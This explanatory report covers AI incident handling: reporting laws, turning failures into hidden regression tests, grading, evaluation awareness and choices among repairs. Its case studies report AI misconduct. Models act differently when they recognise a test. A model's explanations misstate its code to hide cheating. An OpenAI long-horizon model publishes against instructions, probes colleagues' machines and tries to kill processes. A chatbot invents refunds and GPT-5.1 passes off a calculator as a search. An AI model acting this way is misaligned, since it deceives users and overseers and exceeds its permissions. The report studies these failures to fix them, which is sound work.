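A disclosure is much more useful when it includes the total number of runs or sessions, as Anthropic's and AISI's did in 2026. Suppose the chatbot supplier learns that a rival had 10 leaks in 5 million sessions. Counting these data in full gives an updated estimate of (2 + 10 + 3) / (2 + 5 + 1) = 1.9 leaks per million sessions. If the supplier thinks the rival's system is only loosely comparable and gives its data a tenth of the weight, the estimate is 1.7. These estimates are close enough that the two teams don't need to agree on how similar the chatbots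 are.

Finding relevant cases in the AI Incident Database takes some effort. Some of its classification schemes are based on harm and others on technical cause, but Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to every entry. A search for financial loss would return both deepfake scams and invented refunds, which need different safeguards. So the register's owner has to read the cases and ask whether the same condition exists in their own system, which safeguard would have prevented the failure, and when anyone last tested that safeguard.

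Direct disclosures between AI laboratories can work quickly. Anthropic searched its own records and published three incidents within nine days of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Formal procedures are slower; OpenAI lists incidents elsewhere in the industry among the factors in its framework assessments, but it promises to complete those at least every 12 months. A year is too long when laboratories release new models every few weeks, so the register needs its own deadline, perhaps a week, for checking a serious incident elsewhere.

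### Duties to report

Governments increasingly require developers to report incidents. These duties are separate from any duty to repair the system, and a company can meet a reporting deadline without changing its risk register. The table shows the reporting requirements as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Start date | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority for the 24-hour reports |
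| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | The state, through its new digital innovation office |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | August 2, 2026, with limited practical effect so far | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
| EU general-purpose AI code of practice | Voluntary | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |

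The two state laws apply to developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose systems. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) puts New York's threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training. According to Sidhu and colleagues, New York's final text adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a law that covers incident reporting. On November 17, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

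The definition in California's SB 53 is too narrow to cover the year's best-known incident, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The clause on deceptive models requires no injury, but it excludes tests designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

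Other developers will learn little from these reports. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a report must give the nature of the incident, its date, and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. The required contents include neither the cause nor the corrective action. Both states also exempt the reports from their public records laws, so the evidence stays with the government. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed report could help an attacker and companies may be franker in private.

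California will publish a yearly summary, with the first due on January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). CalMatters reporter Johnson (2025) notes that the state will anonymise it, so the public won't know which models were involved. A developer might learn about a new kind of failure from the summary, but a company that builds on another developer's model couldn't check whether that model was involved.

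### Duties to change something

SB 53 requires much less of developers after they report an incident than before. According to National Law Review, a large developer must review its safety framework at least once a year and update it within 30 days of a material change, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer could report an incident on time, review the framework and conclude that nothing needs to change.

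The EU AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety parts of lifts. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate after reporting an incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect later findings about the cause, since a hurried repair might destroy evidence.

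Three other articles in the European Commission's text of the Act connect incidents to the register more directly. *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime. *Article 9* requires them to use those data to look for further risks, keep the risk management system up to date, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Article 20* requires them to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that doesn't comply with the Act. If a system complies but still presents a risk, Article 20 requires the provider only to investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Article 73 also requires corrective action after a serious incident.

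Most of this isn't yet binding. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives August 2, 2026, as the start date for Articles 72 and 73. But the amendments of July 2026, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, postponed Articles 9 and 20 and the rules that classify a system as high-risk. These will apply from December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Until the classification rules apply, it is unclear whether any provider has to follow Articles 72 and 73 in practice. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans isn't due until September 2, 2027.

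The same amendments largely exempt high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to comply. A thorough repair after an incident could therefore bring an older system under the Act when a superficial one would not, and regulators will have to make sure this doesn't discourage thorough repairs.

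According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's AI Office will have sole responsibility for enforcement over many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI within very large online platforms and search engines. If a company ignores an order to take corrective action, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

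Developers can sign the general-purpose AI code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's rules on the models themselves. The code links incidents to updates of risk documents. OpenAI says that, for models covered by the EU rules, a serious incident can lead it to repeat its risk assessment and update the *Model Report*, its account of why the risk is acceptable. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. These reviews make it harder to leave an outdated judgment in place, but a revised report makes the model safer only if the new assessment leads to new safeguards.

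Two voluntary standards deal with the organisation more than the individual model. Under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, organisations should document how they track, respond to and recover from incidents, and tell the people affected. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, is more specific about corrective action, and auditors can certify companies against it. A company that breaks one of the standard's requirements (a *nonconformity*) must look for the cause, check for similar problems elsewhere, act if necessary and review whether the action worked.

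Most of the laws lack that last step. But the standard's wording also leaves a gap, because an incident may occur even though everyone followed the rules. The furniture shop had no requirement that its policy document cover what customers ask about, so an auditor might find no nonconformity in the refund. A company can close the gap by requiring a review of the register after every incident. OpenAI cites both standards as influences and says it works to address root causes after an investigation, but its framework calls for a written retrospective only "if needed".

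## Turning an incident into a lasting evaluation

The furniture shop's risk register requires a review whenever the chatbot gets a new model version. The reviewer will need a new failure rate to compare with January's 10%, so the shop has to keep the test that produced that figure. A *regression test* is an evaluation that a developer keeps permanently to check whether an old failure has come back. In ordinary software, the input that triggered the bug is often a good regression test, but a new version of a learned system can pass on that input and still fail on similar ones.

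### From one complaint to 600 questions

The investigation has already saved the conversation about the late sofa and the chatbot's instructions and settings. The test also needs the policy passages that the harness retrieved for that answer. Naveed and colleagues point out that developers must assess retrieval and answering separately, because otherwise they can't tell whether a poor answer came from missing text, irrelevant text or the model's handling of the right text. For an agent, the record should include every action as well as the final answer, since an agent can reach a correct result through an unsafe step.

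Only a small part of the conversation matters to the failure. To find it, the engineers go back to the version that made the promise, change one element at a time and run each altered conversation 50 times. Suppose the full conversation produces an unsupported promise in 20 of 50 runs. Removing the customer's name and greeting changes the count to 19, and replacing the sofa with a bookcase changes it to 22, differences small enough to be chance. The count drops to zero when the engineers replace the late delivery with a problem the policy covers. They can therefore cut the conversation down to a customer who has a problem the policy omits and wants something done about it. This also removes personal details that the shop has no reason to keep for years.

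Engineers can cut too much when they turn an incident into a test. A bare one-line question looks less like a real customer's message, and the model may recognise it as a test. With an agent, the length of the task may be part of what caused the failure, so the agent could pass a shortened version and still fail the real task. It makes sense to keep a few full-length cases as well.

The engineers then vary the case to cover the whole class of failures. The 600 questions used for the model card entry involve late deliveries, scratches, missing screws and faded fabric. Some customers ask for a fee refund and others for a longer warranty, whether politely, angrily or at the end of a long story.

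Variety matters more than the total. Suppose the engineers had instead taken 12 problems and worded each in 50 ways. A chatbot that handles one question about missing screws well will probably handle the next one well too, so the answers are correlated. If n is the number of questions, m the number on each problem and ρ the correlation between answers on the same problem, the suite is worth about

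n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With a correlation of only 0.1, those 600 questions would be worth about 100. Using 120 problems with five wordings each would raise that to about 430.

The original message stays in the test suite because it takes few resources to run and repeating the same mistake would be embarrassing. But passing this test shows little, because a line that staff added to the chatbot's instructions was probably enough to produce the pass.

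### Hiding questions from the people who train the model

The engineers repairing the chatbot need examples of the failure, so they get 200 of the 600 questions. An employee who has no part in the training keeps the other 400 hidden from them. She divides the questions by problem rather than at random, because a hidden question about missing screws tests little if the engineers have trained the chatbot on a near copy.

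Suppose that, after retraining, the chatbot makes an unsupported promise on 1 of the 200 visible questions (0.5%) and on 28 of the 400 hidden ones (7%). The training mostly taught it the right answers to the visible questions. Without the hidden set, the shop would have believed it had cut the failure rate by 95%, when the rate on new questions had fallen by less than a third.

If the shop prints its test questions in a public post-mortem, a later model may be trained on them by accident. But keeping tests private conflicts with the advice that developers publish them so that the makers of derived models can repeat them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the grading rule, the method for writing questions and a few dozen examples, but keep the hidden set private. Anyone adapting the model can then write a new set of the same kind.

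### The grading rule

Under the shop's rule, an answer fails if a reasonable customer would take it as a commitment to a refund, discount, replacement or warranty that is not in the policy document. "I'll ask a colleague whether we can help with the fee" passes, while "we normally refund the fee in these cases" fails even though it makes no explicit promise. Two employees grade the same 100 answers separately and rewrite the rule wherever they disagree.

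To grade hundreds of answers per version, most developers use a second language model, and they have to measure its errors too. AISI repeatedly revised an automated monitor for cheating in its evaluations to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cases that people had found by hand. AISI described the resulting rates of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor might still miss some cases.

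Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of bad promises and wrongly flags 2% of good answers. If the true failure rate is 10%, the measured rate is 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 2% = 10.8%, which is close to the true rate. If a repair brings the true rate down to 1%, the measured rate is 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the flagged answers are harmless. Someone at the shop therefore has to reread the flagged answers before deciding whether the new version passes.

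Whoever reviews an incident should check what the model did and not rely on its account. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a review of runs that a grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2. The model's explanations made the grader seem mistaken, but closer inspection showed that the numbers in its code differed from those in its explanations by enough to change what the solution did.

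### The threshold, and what blocks a release

The shop decides it can tolerate unsupported promises in at most 3% of answers to questions the policy doesn't cover. The automatic check misses half of these promises, so at the current volume about 90 a year would get past it before staff approval, down from 300.

Failing exactly 3% of the 400 hidden questions does not show that a version's true failure rate is below 3%. The shop therefore allows only six failures, or 1.5%. A version with a true failure rate of 3% would pass this test about 4% of the time, and a version with a true rate of 1% would pass 89% of the time. With 1,200 questions, the shop could allow 25 failures. The test would then reject a 3% version at least as reliably and pass almost every 1% version.

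These odds assume one attempt. If the engineers train 20 versions with a true rate of 3% and test them all on the hidden questions, there is a 59% chance that at least one passes by luck. Although no engineer has seen a question, the shop has used the hidden set to choose a version. It should therefore use a fresh set to test the version it intends to release.

The shop won't release a version of the chatbot that fails this test, because the harm costs money and the rule is clear enough to apply consistently. It also blocks any version that too often refuses refunds customers are entitled to. Other tests are better tracked without blocking a release, such as one for how often the chatbot hands a conversation to staff when it could have answered, because an increase there is only a nuisance.

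If every test can block a release, false alarms will hold up good versions. With 20 independent tests, each with an 11% chance of wrongly failing a good version, a good version would fail at least one about 90% of the time, and staff would soon learn to override them. A test that is tracked but can't block a release is just as easy to ignore, so it needs an owner and a level that triggers a review. OpenAI decided to treat behaviour problems as launch-blocking only after its flattering GPT-4o update had reached users.

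### How many cases a comparison needs

The shop also wants to know whether a new version has become worse at its ordinary work. Suppose the current chatbot settles 70% of requests without help from staff, and the new one settles 67%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of cases needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which statisticians call 80% *power*. Putting in the numbers gives

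n = 7.84 × (0.2100 + 0.2211) / 0.03² ≈ 3,755.

So the shop needs about 3,750 cases per version. With 300 cases each, it would detect the fall only about 12% of the time. Anthropic reported a loss of this size, 3%, in a post-mortem in April 2026. Because the difference is squared, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many cases.

The same formula shows why it is easier to confirm a repair than to detect a small regression later. The shop needs only about 134 questions per version to detect a fall in unsupported promises from 10% to 2%, but about 3,800 per version to detect a rise from 2% to 3% after a later update. That rise would expose customers to 50% more unsupported promises, and a suite that easily confirmed the repair would probably miss it.

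*Paired comparison* tests both versions on the same cases, which reduces the number of cases needed. Cases that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't help show which is better. The comparison depends on the share of *negative flips*, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and the share of flips in the other direction. If D is the share of cases on which the versions disagree and d is the difference in their success rates, the number of cases needed is about 7.84 × (D − d²) / d².

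| Old right, new wrong | Old wrong, new right | Cases needed to detect a fall from 70% to 67% |
|---|---|---|
| 23.1% | 20.1% | 3,750 |
| 11.5% | 8.5% | 1,730 |
| 6% | 3% | 780 |

The top row describes two versions whose successes are unrelated, so pairing doesn't help. The bottom row is more typical of a small update. Randomness in the answers also increases disagreement, but averaging several runs of each question removes some of this noise. Pairing also gives the engineers a list of negative flips to read, so they may see what has gone wrong before a statistical test can confirm it.

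### How suites age

Even hidden test questions go out of date. The shop's best repair may be to write a policy for late orders. A question about a late sofa would then no longer belong to the class, and a grader using the old answer key would mark a legitimate refund as a failure, so whoever edits the policy should also check the test questions. Customers' habits also change. If they start sending photographs of damaged tables, a text-only suite will miss any failures the pictures cause.

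A suite can also become too easy. When every version passes, the shop can't tell from the score which is better and needs harder questions. The old ones are still worth running occasionally as regression tests, to check that past failures haven't returned.

### Models that recognise a test

A newer form of ageing can affect tests that haven't leaked, because models can often tell when they are looking at a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The newest model in each closed-source family scored highest within that family. Among Anthropic's models, the AUC rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

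Those models had been asked to look for tests, but some models mention unprompted that they may be being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

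The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behaved much the same when they said they were being tested. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

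Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in OpenAI's agent safety tests than in comparable real use. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that models behave better when they think someone is watching. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective raised its score substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

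The experiment by peralice gave a different result for Fable 5.2. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one very obvious trap, and peralice calls it tentative. The two studies may conflict less than they appear to, because the line hinted at the test's objective as well as stating that it was a test.

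A model that recognizes a test can therefore score higher or lower than it would in real use, so the shop can't correct for this by adding a fixed margin. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists remedies including making tests resemble real use, limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and suppressing the awareness. Suppression usually requires access to the model's internals, which a shop renting its model doesn't have. The shop can still write questions with the typos and irrelevant detail of real messages and send them through the normal harness. It can also compare the failure rate in the test with the rate in a sample of live conversations on the same subjects.

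### Testing on real conversations

The most direct way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from usage data. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the candidate model write a new one. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly 100% of traditional, mostly synthetic evaluations.

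OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from several GPT-5 releases, with users' identifying details removed. For one release, it registered in advance its predictions of how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur. Across the releases, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or just under 7. The worst errors were around tenfold. The replays would also have revealed a new failure in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator but presented this to users as a search.

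Replaying is harder with agents, because their tools change files and contact other systems. OpenAI built a simulation based on 120,000 runs by agents its employees had used, with a language model imitating the tools' responses. When a model tried to tell simulated runs from real ones, it initially mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had more information, such as the code as it stood at the time.

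If the furniture shop reruns the questions behind last month's 10,000 answers through the old chatbot, it should get about 50 unsupported promises before the automatic check. If the repaired version produces 10, the shop has evidence from its actual mix of questions that the repair helped. It can keep the test up to date with next month's conversations.

Replaying real conversations with a new model is a poor way to catch rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Serious incidents may be rarer than that, so developers still need tests that recreate an incident's conditions. Replays also begin with an earlier model's words. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the last messages in real conversations, but the original model's style still affected how much the conversation looked like a test.

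### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI had to build new evaluations for an unreleased model after the company's existing ones missed serious problems. The model could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026), a limited group inside the company was using the model under monitoring when the new kinds of failure appeared.

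Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a barrier, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and published its work there. It took an hour to get past the barrier, so a 30-minute test would have recorded the model as respecting its limits. OpenAI also found sequences of actions in which each step could look acceptable but nobody would have approved the overall result. Tests that grade one action at a time would miss these sequences.

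OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into adversarial evaluations meant to match real work in content and length. It also trained the model further. The company had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and a model trained to remember them kept to its limits for longer. OpenAI reports that doing better on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. That supports the evaluations more strongly than a good score on them would, but the company gives no figures and doesn't say whether it kept any variants hidden from the people training the model.

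Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards that could pause a session. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of these, the model explored the employee's other machines without good reason and tried but failed to reach colleagues' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. The harm might have been small even if both attempts had succeeded, but if OpenAI rated their severity as low partly because they failed, the ratings were too low.

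The replay mainly tested the safeguards, so it shows little about whether the extra training had made the model less likely to misbehave. OpenAI also gives no counts. Even if the safeguards had caught all of 20 serious actions, their true miss rate could still have been as high as 14%. The company notes that the model may not attempt the same action again, because its behaviour is partly random and the rebuilt situations were imperfect. Situations chosen because they went badly also tend to go better the second time, even without a fix. Running each situation many times, with and without the new safeguards, would separate the safeguards' effect from chance.

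OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The day after it published this account, it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which shows that models could still act outside their limits in a setting the replay had not covered. The incident doesn't contradict the account, because it happened during testing and not in everyday internal use.

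Zvi Mowshowitz warned on his blog, thezvi, that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". Hidden variants reduce this danger by testing for the rest of the failure class, but they can't cover a class that nobody has discovered. OpenAI concluded that no fixed suite can anticipate every behaviour. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) described fixed evaluations as a way to measure known risks, alongside monitoring and adversarial audits.

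Outsiders may soon be able to judge the evaluations themselves. In November 2026, the AI research organisation Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended.

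## Retraining and other repairs

The new tests let the furniture shop reject a chatbot that makes too many unsupported promises, but the shop's engineers still have to build one that makes fewer. Retraining is one option, but it is rarely the fastest. Naveed and colleagues also list correcting data, changing a system's configuration or code, rolling back to an earlier version and restricting what the system can do.

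### Nine repairs compared

| Repair | Typical speed | What it reaches | Main side effect | Right when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Minutes to hours | Everything that changed since the old version | Old faults return | The failure began with a recent version |
| Instruction change | Minutes to days | Situations the instruction describes | The model applies it too widely, or neglects other instructions | The rule is short and the model can follow it |
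| Output filter | Days | Bad answers the filter recognises | Some good answers get blocked | Bad answers are easy to recognise and costly |
| Harness fix | Hours to weeks | Every case that uses the faulty part | Other parts may depend on the old behaviour | The model got the wrong input, tools or permissions |
| Corrected data | Hours for documents the model reads, weeks for training data | Every answer that depends on the data | Old test answers become wrong | The documents or training examples contain errors or gaps |
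| Fine-tuning | Days to weeks | Cases like the training examples, and often others | Lost abilities and changes in unrelated behaviour | The failure persists with correct input and clear instructions |
| Changed reward signal | Weeks | Every kind of answer the reward scores | The model finds new ways to earn the reward | Training rewarded the failure |
| Model editing | Hours to days | One fact or association | Connected facts become wrong | A single, stable fact is wrong |
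| Full retraining | Weeks to months | The whole model | New errors anywhere | The cause runs through the original training data or design |

The speeds are rough estimates. They assume that the team already has the tools it needs, and they leave out the time for testing.

A rollback can stop a new failure before anyone understands it, so it suits the first hours of an incident. But it also removes every improvement made since the old version, including security fixes, and it doesn't help if the old version has the same fault. The shop's versions 1.0 and 1.1 probably make unsupported promises too, so going back to them wouldn't help.

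Changing the instructions is almost as fast, but the wording determines which cases the change covers. The shop's line about delivery fees did not cover the scratched table. A line such as "never promise money" would cover both, but the chatbot might then refuse refunds that customers are owed.

The harm a filter does depends mostly on how many good answers it blocks. The shop's automatic check catches about 25 unsupported promises a month. If it also blocks 1% of the chatbot's nearly 10,000 good answers, that is about 100 good answers lost. This is acceptable if an employee takes over the blocked conversations, but not if customers just get an error message.

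Model editing changes a particular fact directly in the weights. Because facts in a model are connected, changing one can cause errors in others. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) describes a way to measure this damage. The researchers take up to 30 other facts at each distance from one to five links away from the updated fact, keep those the model answered correctly before the update, and count how many it now gets wrong. They also ask 50 unrelated questions to distinguish errors that spread from the edit from a general decline in the model's accuracy. Facts that change often, such as a shop's prices, belong in a document the model reads, where an employee can correct them without changing the weights.

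The shop can combine repairs. Staff can start approving promises of money today, and the support manager can fill the gaps in the policy document this week. If the chatbot's failure rate then falls below the 3% limit on questions the policy still omits, the shop doesn't need to fine-tune the model.

### When retraining is the wrong answer

Retraining is a poor repair when the model responded reasonably to bad input. Naveed and colleagues warn that errors in preparing data can reach an otherwise sound model unnoticed, so they first become visible in its answers.

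Suppose the shop's harness passes only the first half of the policy document to the chatbot. The engineers could fine-tune the chatbot on correct answers about the second half, and it would probably score well on their tests, but it would be answering from memory. If the shop later extended its returns period from 30 to 60 days, the chatbot would keep telling customers they had 30 days, because the harness still wouldn't pass it the relevant page. The retraining would have hidden the fault in the harness and made the next failure harder to explain.

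The investigators' removal test can help engineers choose between retraining and other repairs. If the failure disappears once the model has the right documents, clear instructions and working tools, the engineers should repair whatever normally supplies them. If the failure persists, further training is a reasonable option. Some incidents need both kinds of repair. After its 2026 incidents, for example, Anthropic changed its test environments and also looked for remedies in training.

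Training also can't settle a question the organisation hasn't answered. The chatbot can learn to refer late deliveries to staff, but somebody at the shop still has to decide what those customers should get.

### Turning incidents into training data

If the failure does come from the model, the engineers need examples of what it should have done. They can collect them from customers' complaints, from promises that the automatic check stopped, and from a random sample of ordinary conversations. For each example they save everything the chatbot received, including the policy passages, because training without those passages would teach it to answer from memory. They remove near-copies, since twenty complaints about one late lorry add little variety. They also remove anything that resembles the 400 hidden test questions.

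An employee then writes the answer the chatbot should have given. "We don't refund delivery fees in that case" avoids the false promise, but if the policy doesn't cover the case, the refusal is made up too. The better answer is to pass the customer to a colleague. If the shop trains with a reward signal, employees mark the better of two answers, and they need to follow the same rule.

Employees should also label the cause of each failure, because some failures don't belong in the training data. If the harness dropped the relevant page, the chatbot lacked the information it needed to answer correctly, and training it to give the correct answer anyway would make it more likely to guess.

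Training only on these corrected failures would probably produce a chatbot that sends every question to staff, so the engineers also include cases where the customer really is owed a refund and ordinary questions about delivery times or fabric. No single proportion suits every system, so the practical method is to train several versions on different mixes and compare them on tests kept out of the training data.

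### Why reported failures mislead

Customers report some failures more often than others. They often complain when a promised refund never arrives, but when the chatbot wrongly refuses them a refund, they usually believe it. Suppose the chatbot made the following mistakes in the year before the shop began approving promises.

| Failure | Cases | Share that customers reported | Reports | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
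| Invented refund | 200 | 40% | 80 | 2.5 |
| Invented discount | 100 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Refusal of a refund the customer was owed | 300 | 2% | 6 | 50 |

Wrongful refusals made up half of the failures but only 6 of the 96 reports. If the engineers trained on the reports as they came in, 94% of the examples would train the chatbot to promise less. It would probably wrongly refuse even more refunds. Few customers report those refusals, so complaints might fall while the chatbot got worse.

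To correct this, the engineers can give each example a weight. If customers report failures of type *i* with probability qᵢ, each report of that type stands for 1/qᵢ real cases:

wᵢ = 1 / qᵢ.

Training normally minimises the average *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired answer on each example. With weights, it minimises a weighted average, calculated by multiplying each example's loss by its weight, adding up the results and dividing by the sum of the weights. The 80 reports of invented refunds then count as 200 cases, the 10 reports of discounts as 100, and the 6 reports of wrongful refusals as 300, which restores the true proportions.

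The correction depends on accurate estimates of qᵢ. To get them, employees have to read conversations that nobody complained about. Wrongful refusals occurred in 300 of about 120,000 answers, so a random sample of 2,000 answers would contain only about five. Sampling only from conversations in which a customer asked for a refund would find more wrongful refusals for the same effort.

Large weights also make the result fragile, because the six reported refusals carry half of the total weight. A common measure of how many equally weighted examples a set is worth is

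(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the 96 reports, this gives 600² / 16,500, or about 22. If one of the six refusals has a wrong label, that error counts fifty times. Finding more refusals would be better than relying on such heavy weights. Weighting also can't help with a type of failure that nobody has reported.

The same idea applies when the engineers add ordinary conversations. If a type of case makes up a share pᵢ of real use and a share dᵢ of the training set, weighting each case of that type by pᵢ/dᵢ restores the real mix. Suppose unsupported promises make up half of the training set but only 0.5% of real answers. Their weight is 0.005/0.5 = 0.01, compared with 0.995/0.5 = 1.99 for everything else. With these weights, the training would barely affect the failure that prompted it.

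Engineers often multiply the weight of a harmful failure by an extra factor when retraining. A factor of 20 would raise the failure's share of the total weight from 0.5% to about 9%. This deliberately departs from the mix of cases in real use, so the engineers should record the factor and still test the new model on that mix.

### What further training can damage

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other work, so the model can lose abilities that the new training didn't exercise. This is called *forgetting*. For example, after fine-tuning on refund questions in English, the shop's chatbot might write worse replies to customers who use Spanish. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing in examples of the older work, training only a small set of added weights, or stopping as soon as the failure rate is low enough.

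A reliable warning sign of forgetting could spare developers from testing every ability. One candidate is how far the model's probabilities for possible answers have moved from their old values. Sheng and Lu (2026) note in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* that two teams studying this in 2025 disagreed. Shenfeld and colleagues found it a strong and consistent predictor, while a team led by Howard Chen found its value limited and inconsistent. For now, developers have to test the abilities they care about directly.

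Narrow training can also change seemingly unrelated behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. This broad effect didn't appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the assistant's implied intentions seem to have mattered more than the code. Researchers at OpenAI later found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could restore normal behaviour, so the damage may be easy to repair if someone notices it.

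The shop could make a milder version of this mistake. An employee writing example answers for retraining might have the chatbot refuse a refund by falsely saying "our system won't let me". A few hundred such examples may well have no broad effect, but each shows the chatbot deceiving a customer, and an honest refusal takes no longer to write.

Retraining can impair a useful behavior that closely resembles the one it is meant to remove. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) considers training that makes models less inclined to agree with users. It distinguishes between abandoning a correct answer because a user objects without offering new information and correcting a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. Training against the first can impair the second. A chatbot trained to resist customers who insist on a refund might also ignore a customer who pastes in the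 shop's own email granting one. The shop needs to test both situations, because a chatbot that never changes its answer would pass a test of the first alone.

Changing the reward can affect an even wider range of answers, as it did when OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings before the update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

### Negative flips

Even when a repair succeeds on average, it usually breaks something that worked. The *negative flip rate* (NFR) measures how often this happens:

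NFR = (cases right before and wrong now) / (all cases).

After an update, the new error rate equals the old one, minus the share of cases the update repaired, plus the negative flip rate (NFR), which is the share that went from right to wrong. If an update reduces errors from 10% to 8% and the NFR is 3%, it must have repaired 5% of all cases, because 10% − 5% + 3% = 8%.

The shop could truthfully announce that it had cut errors by a fifth. But the new chatbot would get 300 of its 10,000 monthly answers wrong where the old one would have been right, and these would make up more than a third of the remaining errors. Customers and staff would have had no reason to be wary of those questions. Rolling back would remove these 300 errors but bring back the 500 that the new chatbot had fixed.

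*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers of the same design, trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet on 10.4% of the test images one was right and the other wrong. If those images are split equally between the two, replacing one classifier with the other causes new errors on 5.2% of the test images without improving accuracy. A developer who retrains a model from scratch should therefore expect some new errors even if the data and design stay the same.

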